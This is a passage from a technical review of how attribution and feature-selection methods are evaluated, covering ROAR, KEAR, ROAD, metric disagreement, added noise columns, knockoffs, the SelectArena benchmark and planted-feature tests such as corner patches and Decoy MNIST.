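ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the pattern of removal can reveal the class, much as an encoding selector's mask does. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes images with an object on either the left or the right, where the class is the side the object is on. A sensible method marks the object and ROAR removes it, but the hole still shows which side it was on. The new model can therefore classify the images perfectly, and the method gets a bad score.

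They separate the two sources of information. If x′ is the altered image, M the mask and y the class, then

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left-hand side limits the accuracy of the new model. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the fill makes the mask visible in the image, the last term is zero and all the mask's information counts towards accuracy.

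Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network given only the masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, without pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete images. A second network could tell filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors, so a retrained model could also detect the masks.

Filling removed pixels with black on MNIST hides part of the mask, because a removed background pixel looks the same as one left in place. But removing pixels from a pen stroke leaves visible gaps, and their positions can differ between digits. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as suggested for instance-wise selection, would measure how well the masks predict the digit.

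### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score. The blur uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about the model. Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons on three photographic datasets. Replacing each attribution score with the highest one nearby did so in 74.

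The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they compared the removal of scattered random pixels with the removal of one random rectangle:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is far better by ROAR's standard, although neither choice depends on a model. Removing a scattered pixel leaves neighbours with nearly the same value, while removing a rectangle can erase a whole wing. This gives a method with smooth maps an advantage over one with fine-grained maps, even if both describe the model equally well.

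Song and colleagues' result means that a better ROAR score is not enough to conclude that a map reveals more about the model. An MNIST benchmark could check for this bias by adding random rectangles and blurred versions of each map as controls. Smoothing a noisy attribution map can still give a better estimate of which region matters, even though it adds no information.

### The sign problem and its proposed repair

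In November 2025, Cai and colleagues identified another fault in ROAR. Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain, even though they can be highly informative.

A pixel can even raise the logit for a class and still get a negative score for that class. In an invented example, a stroke raises a network's logit for 9 from 2.0 to 2.2 and its logit for 4 from 1.0 to 2.0. If these are the only classes, the probability of 9 falls from 73% to 55%. The stroke's score for 9 is negative because it raises the logit for 4 by more.

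ROAR then makes the stroke more informative. It removes the stroke from images of a 4, because its score there is positive, but leaves it in images of a 9. The new model can learn that the stroke indicates a 9, because it now rarely appears in 4s. Cai and colleagues show MNIST examples in which the surviving pixels of a 9 form a 4 and those of a 7 form a 1.

The main proposed fix is KEAR (keep and retrain), which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy indicates better attribution. KAFT-C, a version that needs less compute, keeps the same pixels but retrains only the last layer of the original network, on a tenth of the data. |RAFT-C| also retrains only the last layer, but after removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores, so lower accuracy is better.

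The table gives accuracy on MNIST after removing 90% of the pixels. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Test | Better score | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 78.62% | 88.93% | 89.30% | 97.02% |
| KEAR | Higher | 78.62% | 94.38% | 97.34% | 98.99% |
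| KAFT-C | Higher | 32.87% | 59.15% | 74.22% | 96.47% |
| \|RAFT-C\| | Lower | 32.87% | 22.07% | 23.05% | 11.35% |

Integrated Gradients ranks last under ROAR and first under the other three tests. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the repair because they expected Integrated Gradients to do best on theoretical grounds. This reasoning is partly circular, since it uses an expected ranking of methods to validate the test that ranks them. Their ImageNet results also include a network for which Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random scores.

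Blank images explain the 11.35% accuracy more simply than a good attribution map does. An MNIST digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, so at most 400 pixels contain ink. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all other pixels a score of zero. Removing the 706 pixels with the largest scores therefore leaves every test image practically blank. A network that always answers "1" is right 11.35% of the time. Ranking pixels by brightness, without any model, would give the same result.

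Masks can also leak class information under KEAR. Accuracy reached 98.99% with 78 pixels per image, compared with 99.04% for the original network with all 784. The method may have selected informative pixels, but the positions of those pixels could also have revealed the class, and Cai and colleagues report no test on the masks alone. Such a test is even more important for a high KEAR score than for ROAR, because leakage makes a method look better under KEAR and worse under ROAR.

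### ROAD and testing without retraining

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original model and uses a fill that is hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise.

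This fill made the results more consistent on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first:

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, constant fill | Rank correlation, ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
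| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods once the fill was harder to detect, so they dropped the retraining step. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

ROAD has limits too. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. Qin and colleagues say that ROAD's fill doesn't work when very few pixels remain.

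On MNIST, ROAD's fill can restore what the test removes. If a pen stroke is three pixels wide and the test removes one pixel from its centre, all eight neighbours are ink, so the fill is ink too. ROAD can therefore show a model's reliance on a pixel only when the pixel's neighbours don't supply the same information. ISOLET's columns have no known neighbours, so an equivalent fill would have to predict each missing column from the remaining ones.

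### The definition behind each test

These tests are often called measures of "faithfulness", but they do not share one definition of correctness.

| Test | What a good score suggests | Definition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | This model's output depends on the top pixels, for the chosen fill | Model reliance |
| Digit conversion | The top pixels decide between two digits for this model | Model reliance |
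| ROAD | The model depends on information that neighbouring pixels can't replace | Model reliance |
| ROAR | A new model can't recover the class from what remains | Data relevance |
| KEAR | A new model can recover the class from the kept pixels or their positions | Data relevance |
| KAFT-C | The original model's inner layers still extract the class from the kept pixels | Mainly model reliance |

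Because ROAR and deletion serve different definitions, they can legitimately disagree. Disagreement between two tests of model reliance is more worrying.

### How much the metrics disagree

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) give an example of such disagreement in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They compared three attribution methods on MNIST digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, using two metrics that are both meant to measure how closely an attribution map follows the model's behaviour. The plain gradient ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

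Gevaert and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, using 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Correlations between most metrics were low. They calculated these correlations over images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. A low correlation therefore means that two metrics give high scores to different images, not necessarily that they rank the methods differently.

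Results also varied by dataset. On MNIST, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format and was tested with the same network design, several methods, including SmoothGrad, did much worse than the rest. DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it, on most MNIST images for almost all metrics, but on ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images for most metrics. A ranking from MNIST is therefore weak evidence about larger images and may not even hold for Fashion-MNIST.

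The model matters as well. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods in 26 combinations of photographic dataset, network and removal order. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong:

| What changed between two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
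| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

Rankings were stable only between stages of training the same network. Replacing the ordinary fill with ROAD's did not produce a strong correlation between any of the four combinations tested.

Meta-Rank combines the rankings into one. For each pair of methods, it computes the share P of combinations in which one beats the other and converts it to log(P / (1 − P)). It then finds the scores that best fit these values across all pairs. The gradient multiplied by the input scored highest at 2.32, just ahead of Integrated Gradients at 2.07. Pooling reduces the influence of any one network or dataset, but it keeps any bias that all the combinations share, such as a preference for smooth maps.

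Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of 15 methods on photographs, using nine metrics, shows how a single metric can mislead. Two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map whichever class was being explained, with similarities of 0.9999 and 0.98 out of 1. Yet their highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 78% and 84% of images, so they would have done well on a benchmark based on human evidence alone.

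Deletion and insertion also ranked methods differently in this study. Among the 13 methods tested on both networks, the absolute size of the gradient came last on deletion and sixth on insertion.

The study's main question was whether Integrated Gradients improves when an image-generating model supplies the baseline and a curved path from it. Kavak and Wachinger found that a straight line from random noise did as well or better:

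| Version of Integrated Gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Generative model, better of two | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random-noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 random-noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline came second to last on deletion here, although it led in Cai and colleagues' repaired tests. The fill may explain part of the difference. Cai and colleagues overwrote pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients used, which favours that method. Kavak and Wachinger used the dataset's mean colour, which is probably closer to the centre of their noise baselines than to black. The fill can't explain all of the improvement from noise baselines, because the averaged noise version also distinguished best between classes, and that metric uses no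 fill. A benchmark should report both the baseline and the fill, and repeat the ranking with a second fill.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström and colleagues' MetaQuantus framework evaluates metrics instead of attribution methods. It makes two kinds of change to the input image or the model's parameters. After a small change that leaves the prediction the same, the metric's scores should stay nearly the same. After a disruptive, random change, they should change clearly. A metric that fails the first check is too sensitive to noise, and one that fails the second hardly responds to what it is supposed to measure.

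These checks need no ground truth, but they only show whether a metric is reliable. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers they can't determine whether a metric measures what it is meant to. A metric that consistently favours blurred maps could pass both checks. To detect that bias, researchers need images in which they know the important pixels, for example because they planted them.

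## Adding features known to be irrelevant

Researchers who don't know which of a dataset's features are relevant can still add features they know are irrelevant. They usually append columns of random numbers, run a selection method on the enlarged dataset and count how many of the added columns it picks. For example, they could add 784 random numbers to the 784 pixels of each MNIST image, drawing new numbers for every image. The random numbers carry no information about the digit, so each added column that the method selects is a mistake.

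Counting the noise columns in a selection reveals some false selections but can't confirm that any selected pixel is relevant. Some of those pixels may be useless too, so the share of noise columns is only a lower bound on the selection's false discovery rate.

A noise column must be independent of both the label and the other features, because otherwise it could be a suppressor, like b in the earlier example. Randomly generated numbers meet both conditions, but a real column that looks unrelated to the label may not.

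### The score that random choice would get

Benchmarks usually report precision, the share of selected columns that come from the original data. With d original columns and m noise columns, random selection has an expected precision of d / (d + m). The figures below are for 50 columns chosen at random from the enlarged MNIST data.

| Noise columns added | Noise columns selected, on average | Standard deviation | Expected precision |
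|---|---|---|---|
| 392 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7% |
| 784 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 50.0% |
| 2,352 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 25.0% |

A precision of 60% is therefore worse than chance with 392 noise columns. With 784 it is better than chance, but only by 1.4 standard deviations, so a single run would be weak evidence that the method can recognise noise. One way to compare results across noise levels is to rescale them as

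(precision − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for random choice and 1 for a selection without any noise columns.

### Original pixels can be useless too

Precision overstates success on MNIST because it counts every pixel as a good choice. A faulty method that selects the 50 columns that vary least would choose only from MNIST's 65 constant pixels. Its precision would be 100%, although a classifier trained on those pixels could only give the same answer for every image.

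Random selection has the same problem to a lesser degree. With 784 noise columns added, a random 50 contains on average 25 noise columns, two pixels that never change, 15 that hardly change and eight that vary appreciably. Its precision is 50%, but only 16% of its columns are likely to be of much use. A benchmark on MNIST should report these groups separately, or remove the near-constant pixels before adding noise. Removing only the 65 constant pixels would leave about 470 that hardly ever change.

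*A Contrast Based Feature Selection Algorithm for High-dimensional Data set* (Cao and Zhang, 2024) includes nMNIST-AWGN, a dataset of MNIST images with white Gaussian noise added to the pixel values. It still has 784 features, and most of them are still informative, only less so. Accuracy on this dataset therefore shows how well a method copes with poor measurements, not whether it rejects irrelevant features. However, the 65 pixels that are constant in MNIST contain only noise in nMNIST-AWGN, so a benchmark could count how many of them each method selects.

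### Which columns to add

Gaussian noise is the most common choice, but it can differ from the real columns in ways unrelated to relevance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. No pixel can then have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a filter that picks the 50 columns with the highest variance would select only noise, giving a precision of 0%. If the pixels keep their original scale of 0 to 255, the same filter would select only pixels, giving a precision of 100%.

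Shuffled copies avoid this problem. The researcher copies a real column and randomly reorders its values across the examples, which breaks the copy's link to the label but keeps its range, variance and share of zeros. A shuffled border pixel is as blank as the original. The variance filter gives each pixel and its copy the same score, so its precision would be about 50%, and avoiding border pixels wouldn't raise it.

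Shuffling each column separately removes the resemblance between neighbouring pixels in the copies, and a method could reject the copies for that reason alone. Shuffling whole images instead would keep this structure. In effect, each digit would get a second, randomly chosen digit beside it, in a frame of 28 by 56 pixels. The second digit would look like real data and be irrelevant only because it has no connection with the label.

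Methods that ignore labels need separate treatment. The concrete autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all its inputs, including the added noise columns. No other column can predict a noise column, so selecting it may be the only way to reconstruct it. Selecting noise would be an error for classification but not for reconstruction. The benchmark could avoid this conflict by training the decoder to reconstruct only the original columns.

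Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, argue that completely random columns are rare in practice and too easy to reject. They added three kinds of column to 12 real datasets:

- **Random features** are Gaussian noise.
- **Corrupted features** are copies of real columns with Gaussian noise added to their values.
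- **Second-order features** are products of randomly chosen real columns, like those that data scientists create by hand.

All the selection methods tested picked fewer random features than corrupted or second-order ones. The methods' feature rankings also agreed most when the added features were random and least when they were second-order (products of features). Random features are therefore the easiest of the three to reject, and a good score on them is weak evidence that a method can reject the other two.

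The answer is less clear in harder cases, such as corrupted copies of real features. A corrupted copy adds nothing once its original is available, but it still carries information. If the original has a standard deviation of 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the copy and the original have a correlation of 0.89, and selecting the copy instead of the original may reduce accuracy only slightly.

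An added column containing the product of two features can even be better than the features themselves. If the label is that product, as in an earlier example, the added column is sufficient by itself, and a benchmark that counted selecting it as an error would penalise the best possible answer. Cherepanova and colleagues make the same point about second-order features in general, and they judge selections by the accuracy of a model trained on them.

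They also tuned both the selection methods and the final networks for each dataset. In the test where half of all columns were random and the final model was a multilayer perceptron, they ranked ten options on each dataset and averaged the ranks:

| Selection method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 |
| XGBoost importance | 2.33 |
| Univariate F-test | 2.66 |
| Random forest importance | 2.91 |
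| LassoNet | 5.16 |
| No selection | 8.08 |

Cherepanova and colleagues' own method, Deep Lasso, trains a network with a penalty on how strongly its loss responds to each input, so that the network learns to ignore unhelpful columns. When the added columns were random, it only tied with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, and a simple statistical test came close behind. They report that Deep Lasso's clear advantage appears with corrupted and second-order features, so a benchmark with only random columns would have missed it.

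Their results also show that networks don't reliably ignore noise. Without feature selection, the perceptron's accuracy on a dataset of eye movements was 53.8% when half the columns were random and 50.2% when three-quarters were. Selecting features with XGBoost raised the 53.8% to 59.0%. A high attribution score for a noise column may therefore be correct, because the network may be using that column.

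### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial column designed to be as similar as possible to a particular real one, apart from its connection with the label. *Panning for Gold*, the paper cited earlier for its definition of relevance, sets two conditions for the knockoffs x̃_1, …, x̃_d of the features x_1, …, x_d:

1. **Exchangeability.** Swapping any group of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2d columns unchanged.
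2. **No extra information.** The knockoffs are independent of the label once the real features are known. Creating them without looking at the labels ensures this.

Shuffled copies usually fail the first condition. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, swapping one with its shuffled copy reduces the correlation to about 0. A knockoff of the first pixel must also have a correlation of 0.9 with the second pixel.

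Because of this similarity, knockoffs can be used to choose features as well as to test methods. The procedure computes an importance score for every real column and every knockoff, and takes the difference

W_j = (score of x_j) − (score of x̃_j)

A null feature (one that is independent of the label given all the others) and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are false. The procedure finds the smallest threshold t > 0 for which

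(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features with W_j ≥ t. If 50 features are above the threshold and four are below its negative, the ratio is 5/50, or 10%. The guarantee is that the false discovery rate, averaged over repeated datasets, is at most q. It holds for any relationship between features and label, as long as the distribution of the features is known.

For MNIST and ISOLET, researchers would have to estimate that distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* shows that the false discovery rate can then exceed q by an amount that depends on the estimation errors. Redundant features also cause a problem. In the three-feature example, x3 is an exact copy of x1, so exchangeability forces the knockoff of x1 to equal x3, and therefore x1. No score can then distinguish x1 from its knockoff, so the procedure has no basis for selecting x1. Neighbouring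 MNIST pixels are similar enough that the procedure would probably miss many useful ones.

Replacing noise columns with knockoffs also needs care, because a knockoff of an informative pixel resembles that pixel's neighbours and so is usually correlated with the digit. A method that selects such a knockoff has chosen a column that can help predict the digit by itself, even though it adds no information to the full set of real pixels.

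| Added column | What it shares with real columns | Is selecting it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Nothing, unless the scale is matched | Yes, for predicting the label |
| Shuffled copy | The values of one real column | Yes, for predicting the label |
| Shuffled whole image | The values and their correlations | Yes, for predicting the label |
| Corrupted copy | Most of the information in one column | Only in that the original is at least as good |
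| Product of two columns | Information from both | Not necessarily, and it can be the best choice |
| Knockoff | The values and the correlations with other real columns | Only if the real columns make it unnecessary |

### Gisette, Madelon and Boston Housing

The best-known use of added noise on MNIST is Gisette, a dataset made for a feature selection challenge at the 2003 NIPS conference. The task is to distinguish the easily confused digits four and nine. The organisers took pixels from the part of the image that separates the two, added products of pixels, and then added irrelevant features, which they called probes. Half of the 5,000 features are probes, randomly ordered among the rest. Competitors did not know which features were probes, so the organisers could check how many probes each competitor had selected. Selecting features at random would give a precision of 50%.

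Madelon, from the same challenge, is entirely artificial. Its designers placed clusters of points at the corners of a five-dimensional cube and randomly assigned each cluster to one of two classes. Its 500 features are the five that determine the class, 15 linear combinations of those five and 480 distractors (Liao, Rivoir and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Feature Selection Using a Novel Complementary Feature Mask*). A random choice of 50 features would include, on average, only two of the 20 useful ones.

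Liao and colleagues tested two neural selection methods on both datasets, as well as on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the reduced ISOLET file. They selected between 1% and 10% of the features and trained three kinds of classifier on each subset. On Madelon, accuracy fell as the subsets grew, for both methods and all three classifiers. Liao and colleagues suggest that the larger subsets include more distractors. The largest subsets, with 50 features, must contain at least 30. The fall therefore reflects the sensitivity of the classifiers more than the quality of the selection. Counting the distractors among the first 20 features would have tested the selection directly, but the paper reports only accuracy.

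Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet on Boston Housing, a dataset of house prices, after adding 13 columns of Gaussian noise to its 13 features. Test error was lowest when LassoNet selected 13 columns, 12 of which were original features. A random choice of 13 columns would include 6.5 original features on average, and at least 12 only about once in 61,000 attempts. LassoNet clearly separated most of the noise from the original features, but this is a single run on a small dataset.

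Lemhadri and colleagues call the 12 original columns "true predictors" and take the result as evidence of controlled feature selection. Neither description is fully justified, because nobody has established that all 13 original columns help to predict the price, and LassoNet has no guarantee like that of knockoffs. One wrong column in 13 is an observed error rate of 8%, and the rate could be higher on other data.

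### SelectArena

The largest test of this kind is part of SelectArena, the 2026 benchmark by Schäfer and colleagues. It compares 14 selection methods and random choice on its 71 tables, which have between 10 and 22,215 features. Each method must return exactly k features within an hour. If it runs out of time, random features fill the rest of its subset where the software allows this. The five values of k depend on the size of the table, and would be 4, 10, 28, 86 and 259 for a table with as many columns as MNIST.

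Five kinds of model then make predictions from the selected features. They range from a linear model to TabICLv2, a large network pretrained for tabular data. The benchmark separately measures running time, stability under resampling and what Schäfer and colleagues call validity. To measure validity, they add Gaussian noise columns equal to 50%, 75% or 100% of the original number of features and report precision. They prefer this test to ROAR because ROAR is sensitive to redundant features.

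SelectArena gives noise as a percentage of the original columns, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues give it as a percentage of all columns. Their 50% is therefore the same as SelectArena's 100%, and their 75% means three noise columns for every original one.

Schäfer and colleagues exclude image data partly because treating pixels as ordinary table columns requires specialist knowledge. The same rule covers data derived from other sources, such as sound, so it would also exclude ISOLET. They also exclude data that needs special splits, as ISOLET does to keep any speaker from appearing in both the training and test sets. Their software removes constant and duplicate columns before selection, which prevents the worst of the problem with MNIST's border pixels.

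The table shows results for some of the methods. The second column gives the average reduction in prediction error, without added noise, compared with random selection. The last two columns give precision, rescaled so that the benchmark's own random selection scores 0.

| Method | Reduction in error | Precision, 50% noise | Precision, 100% noise | Rescaled, 50% noise | Rescaled, 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
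| Random forest importance | 26.2% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mutual information | 23.8% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 23.8% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| F-test | 22.8% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| mRMR | 21.7% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Markov blanket | 21.2% | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Random selection | 0% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplacian score | −18.6% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

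Random forest importance gave the best predictions but only middling precision, and CART rejected noise little better than chance. One likely reason is that a tree can split a column of Gaussian numbers in many places but a yes/no column in only one, so it can find a split on a noise column that happens to fit the training examples. Adding shuffled copies of the real columns instead would remove this difference.

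The Laplacian score had the opposite result. It rejected noise nearly as well as the best methods, but its selections predicted worse than random ones. It ignores the labels and prefers columns whose values are similar in similar examples. Independent noise lacks this pattern, so the method rejects it easily. But many real columns have the pattern without being useful for prediction, and the method can't separate these from the useful ones. High precision therefore doesn't by itself show that a method finds relevant features.

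Schäfer and colleagues report that every method's precision falls as they add noise, slightly for the F-test and much more for the Markov blanket method. Much of the decline occurs because the added features lower the precision expected by chance. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the Markov blanket method loses 16 points and random selection loses 18. After rescaling to account for chance, random forest importance, CART and mRMR all score slightly higher with more noise.

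The Markov blanket method did worse than random selection at all three noise levels. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it removes redundant features, which are common in real data. A noise feature doesn't duplicate any other feature, so the method can keep it while removing real ones.

The same mechanism is visible in the formula for mRMR, which adds features one at a time and scores each candidate as

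(information about the label) − (average information shared with the features already selected)

A noise column has almost no information about the label and almost no overlap with other columns, so mRMR scores it at about 0. A real column with 0.3 units of information about the label and an average overlap of 0.5 scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so mRMR selects the noise column instead. Mutual information, which ignores overlap, had 13 points higher precision at both noise levels shown. The two implementations also estimate information differently, which may account for part of the gap.

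Choosing a noise column over a redundant real one need not harm prediction. If the real column adds no information to the features already selected, it is as useless as the noise column, but only the noise column lowers precision. On MNIST, a method that avoids near-duplicate pixels could therefore have lower precision than one that picks a cluster of them, even if the first method's subset predicts better.

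SelectArena's results can't be transferred directly to the neural methods that researchers usually compare on MNIST. Schäfer and colleagues left out LassoNet, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X because too few of the surveys and benchmarks they reviewed included them. They also acknowledge that independent Gaussian noise is simpler than what methods face in practice.

They recommend the F-test when the selected features need to be interpretable, because it combines high precision with high stability and reasonable accuracy. The F-test scores each column separately, so it rejects independent noise easily and is unaffected by redundancy between columns. For the same reason, it can miss columns that are informative only in combination. Precision doesn't detect this, because selecting other original columns instead gives the same score.

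## Planting features known to matter

Noise columns test whether a method rejects useless features. To test whether it finds useful ones, a benchmark needs features that a model must use to predict accurately. Researchers can create these by altering real data, but it is hard to ensure that the trained model uses the altered features and not the original content, which may predict the label just as well.

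Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A model trained on a mix of these and ordinary hospital images could predict cancer from the timestamp or from signs of disease, and high accuracy wouldn't show which. Their procedure for two classes removes the second option:

1. Reassign the labels. Each example keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. At r = 0.5 the new label is a coin toss, so nothing in the original image predicts it.
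2. Change a small part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a model on the altered images and new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A model that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so one that clearly exceeds this limit must use the change.

With more than two classes, a table gives the probability that each old label becomes each new one, and the limit is the table's largest entry. If every MNIST digit gets one of ten new labels at random, the limit is 10%.

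### How much credit the plant receives

Zhou and colleagues score an attribution map by the share of its total that falls on the planted features F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

where s_i is the score of feature i. If a model uses only F, this share should be close to 100%, whatever the size of F. A map of random scores gives F a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers.

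Researchers trained 100 networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. They altered the images in one class in one of five ways: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. They then scored five attribution methods on the 70% of networks whose test accuracy exceeded 95%. No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution on the altered region, which covered 40% of the image on average. The best method, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put 69% there.

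SHAP's success also depended on the type of change. As accuracy rose during training, the networks must have relied more on the altered region, but only SHAP's attributions for watermarks clearly reflected this. SHAP also did better on larger watermarks than on smaller ones, although people need attribution methods most for artefacts that are hard to see.

For some of these changes, 100% is too strict a target. Darkening the centre of a photograph changes its pixels without replacing them, so a network can compare the centre with the edges to detect whether the centre is unusually dark. The edges then act as suppressors, because they help cancel natural differences in brightness. They can therefore contribute to high accuracy, although Zhou and colleagues say that features outside the altered region can't. Overwriting pixels with values that don't depend on the originals avoids the problem.

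The same procedure can test methods that select features. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network that weights words by attention was over 97% accurate, but these words received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text. Models that first select words and then classify using only those words did much better, and nearly all chose close to the best possible set.

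In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The selection models still chose almost only articles, but some came from the random half. An image benchmark can copy this by adding a second, identical patch whose presence is unrelated to the label.

### A corner patch on MNIST

In a minimal MNIST version, the researcher discards the digit labels and assigns each image to class 0 or class 1 by a fair coin toss. The researcher then turns the 3 by 3 block of pixels in the top left corner white in class 1 images only.

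The digit is unrelated to the coin toss, so a model that ignores the corner has an expected accuracy of 50%. With 10,000 test images the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and such a model would reach 52% by luck about once in 30,000 attempts. A model with test accuracy clearly above 50% must therefore use those nine pixels. Training accuracy can't show this, because a large network can memorise random labels. Test accuracy should be close to 100% before scoring begins, since a model at 60% may be basing many of its answers on something else.

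A model can rely on just one of the nine patch pixels, because they are black in practically every original image and a single white one reveals the class. A method that selects only that pixel is correct, but its true positive rate is 11%. The benchmark should instead count a selection as successful if it includes at least one patch pixel, and use the false discovery rate to penalise pixels outside the patch.

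With a different planting design, it is fair to require a method to find every planted feature. The researcher sets five separate border pixels to black or white by independent coin tosses and puts an image in class 1 if at least three are white. A model that ignores one of the five does no better than chance when the other four split two and two, which happens 37.5% of the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most 81.25%, so a model clearly above that must use all five.

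In the patch test, the evidence for class 0 is the absence of a patch. A correct attribution map for a class 0 image may therefore highlight a blank corner, which a person would probably call a mistake. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight that corner at all, because it gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

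They therefore score every image on the union of regions that any of the changes could affect. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can classify both by looking only at the top. An attribution method is then correct to credit the blank top edge of a negative image. On MNIST, a simpler remedy is to put a patch in the same corner for both classes, light grey for one and dark grey for the other.

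Reliance becomes uncertain if the original label still predicts the new one. Suppose the benchmark uses only 3s and 8s and keeps 90% of the labels. A model can then reach 90% from the digit alone. One with 99% accuracy must use the patch in some images, but it may use the digit as well, and no single split of the credit is correct. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to set a lower limit on the patch's share:

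share of the patch ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

where p is the model's accuracy. For a perfect model this is 1.5 − r, which gives 100% at r = 0.5, 60% at r = 0.9 and 50% at r = 1.

The limit can be misleading because it depends on how much information the patch carries about the label, not on whether the model uses the patch. At r = 1, the patch would get at least half the credit even if the model did not use it at all. Assigning labels by coin toss is the safest choice because any accurate model must then use the patch.

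### Decoys that compete with the digit

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made Decoy MNIST by adding a 4 by 4 grey square to a random corner of each MNIST image, keeping the original labels. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a very dark one. In the test images, the shade was random.

Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the ordinary MNIST test set. The drop shows that it relied heavily on the squares. But guessing would give about 10%, so the network also used the digits. An answer key containing only the square would therefore be wrong for this network.

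How much a network relies on a decoy also depends on the design. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each corner of every image and uses a different kind of network, whose accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.5%. All 64 decoy pixels in an image have the same shade, so a method could reasonably select any of them.

Ross and colleagues also showed that a network may use only one of two features that each predict the class perfectly. In images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels, one class had four matching corners and three different colours in the middle of the top row, and the other class had neither. The network learned the corner rule in every run. When the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. A correct explanation of either network would have lost marks against an answer key that listed both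 sets of pixels.

### Composite images

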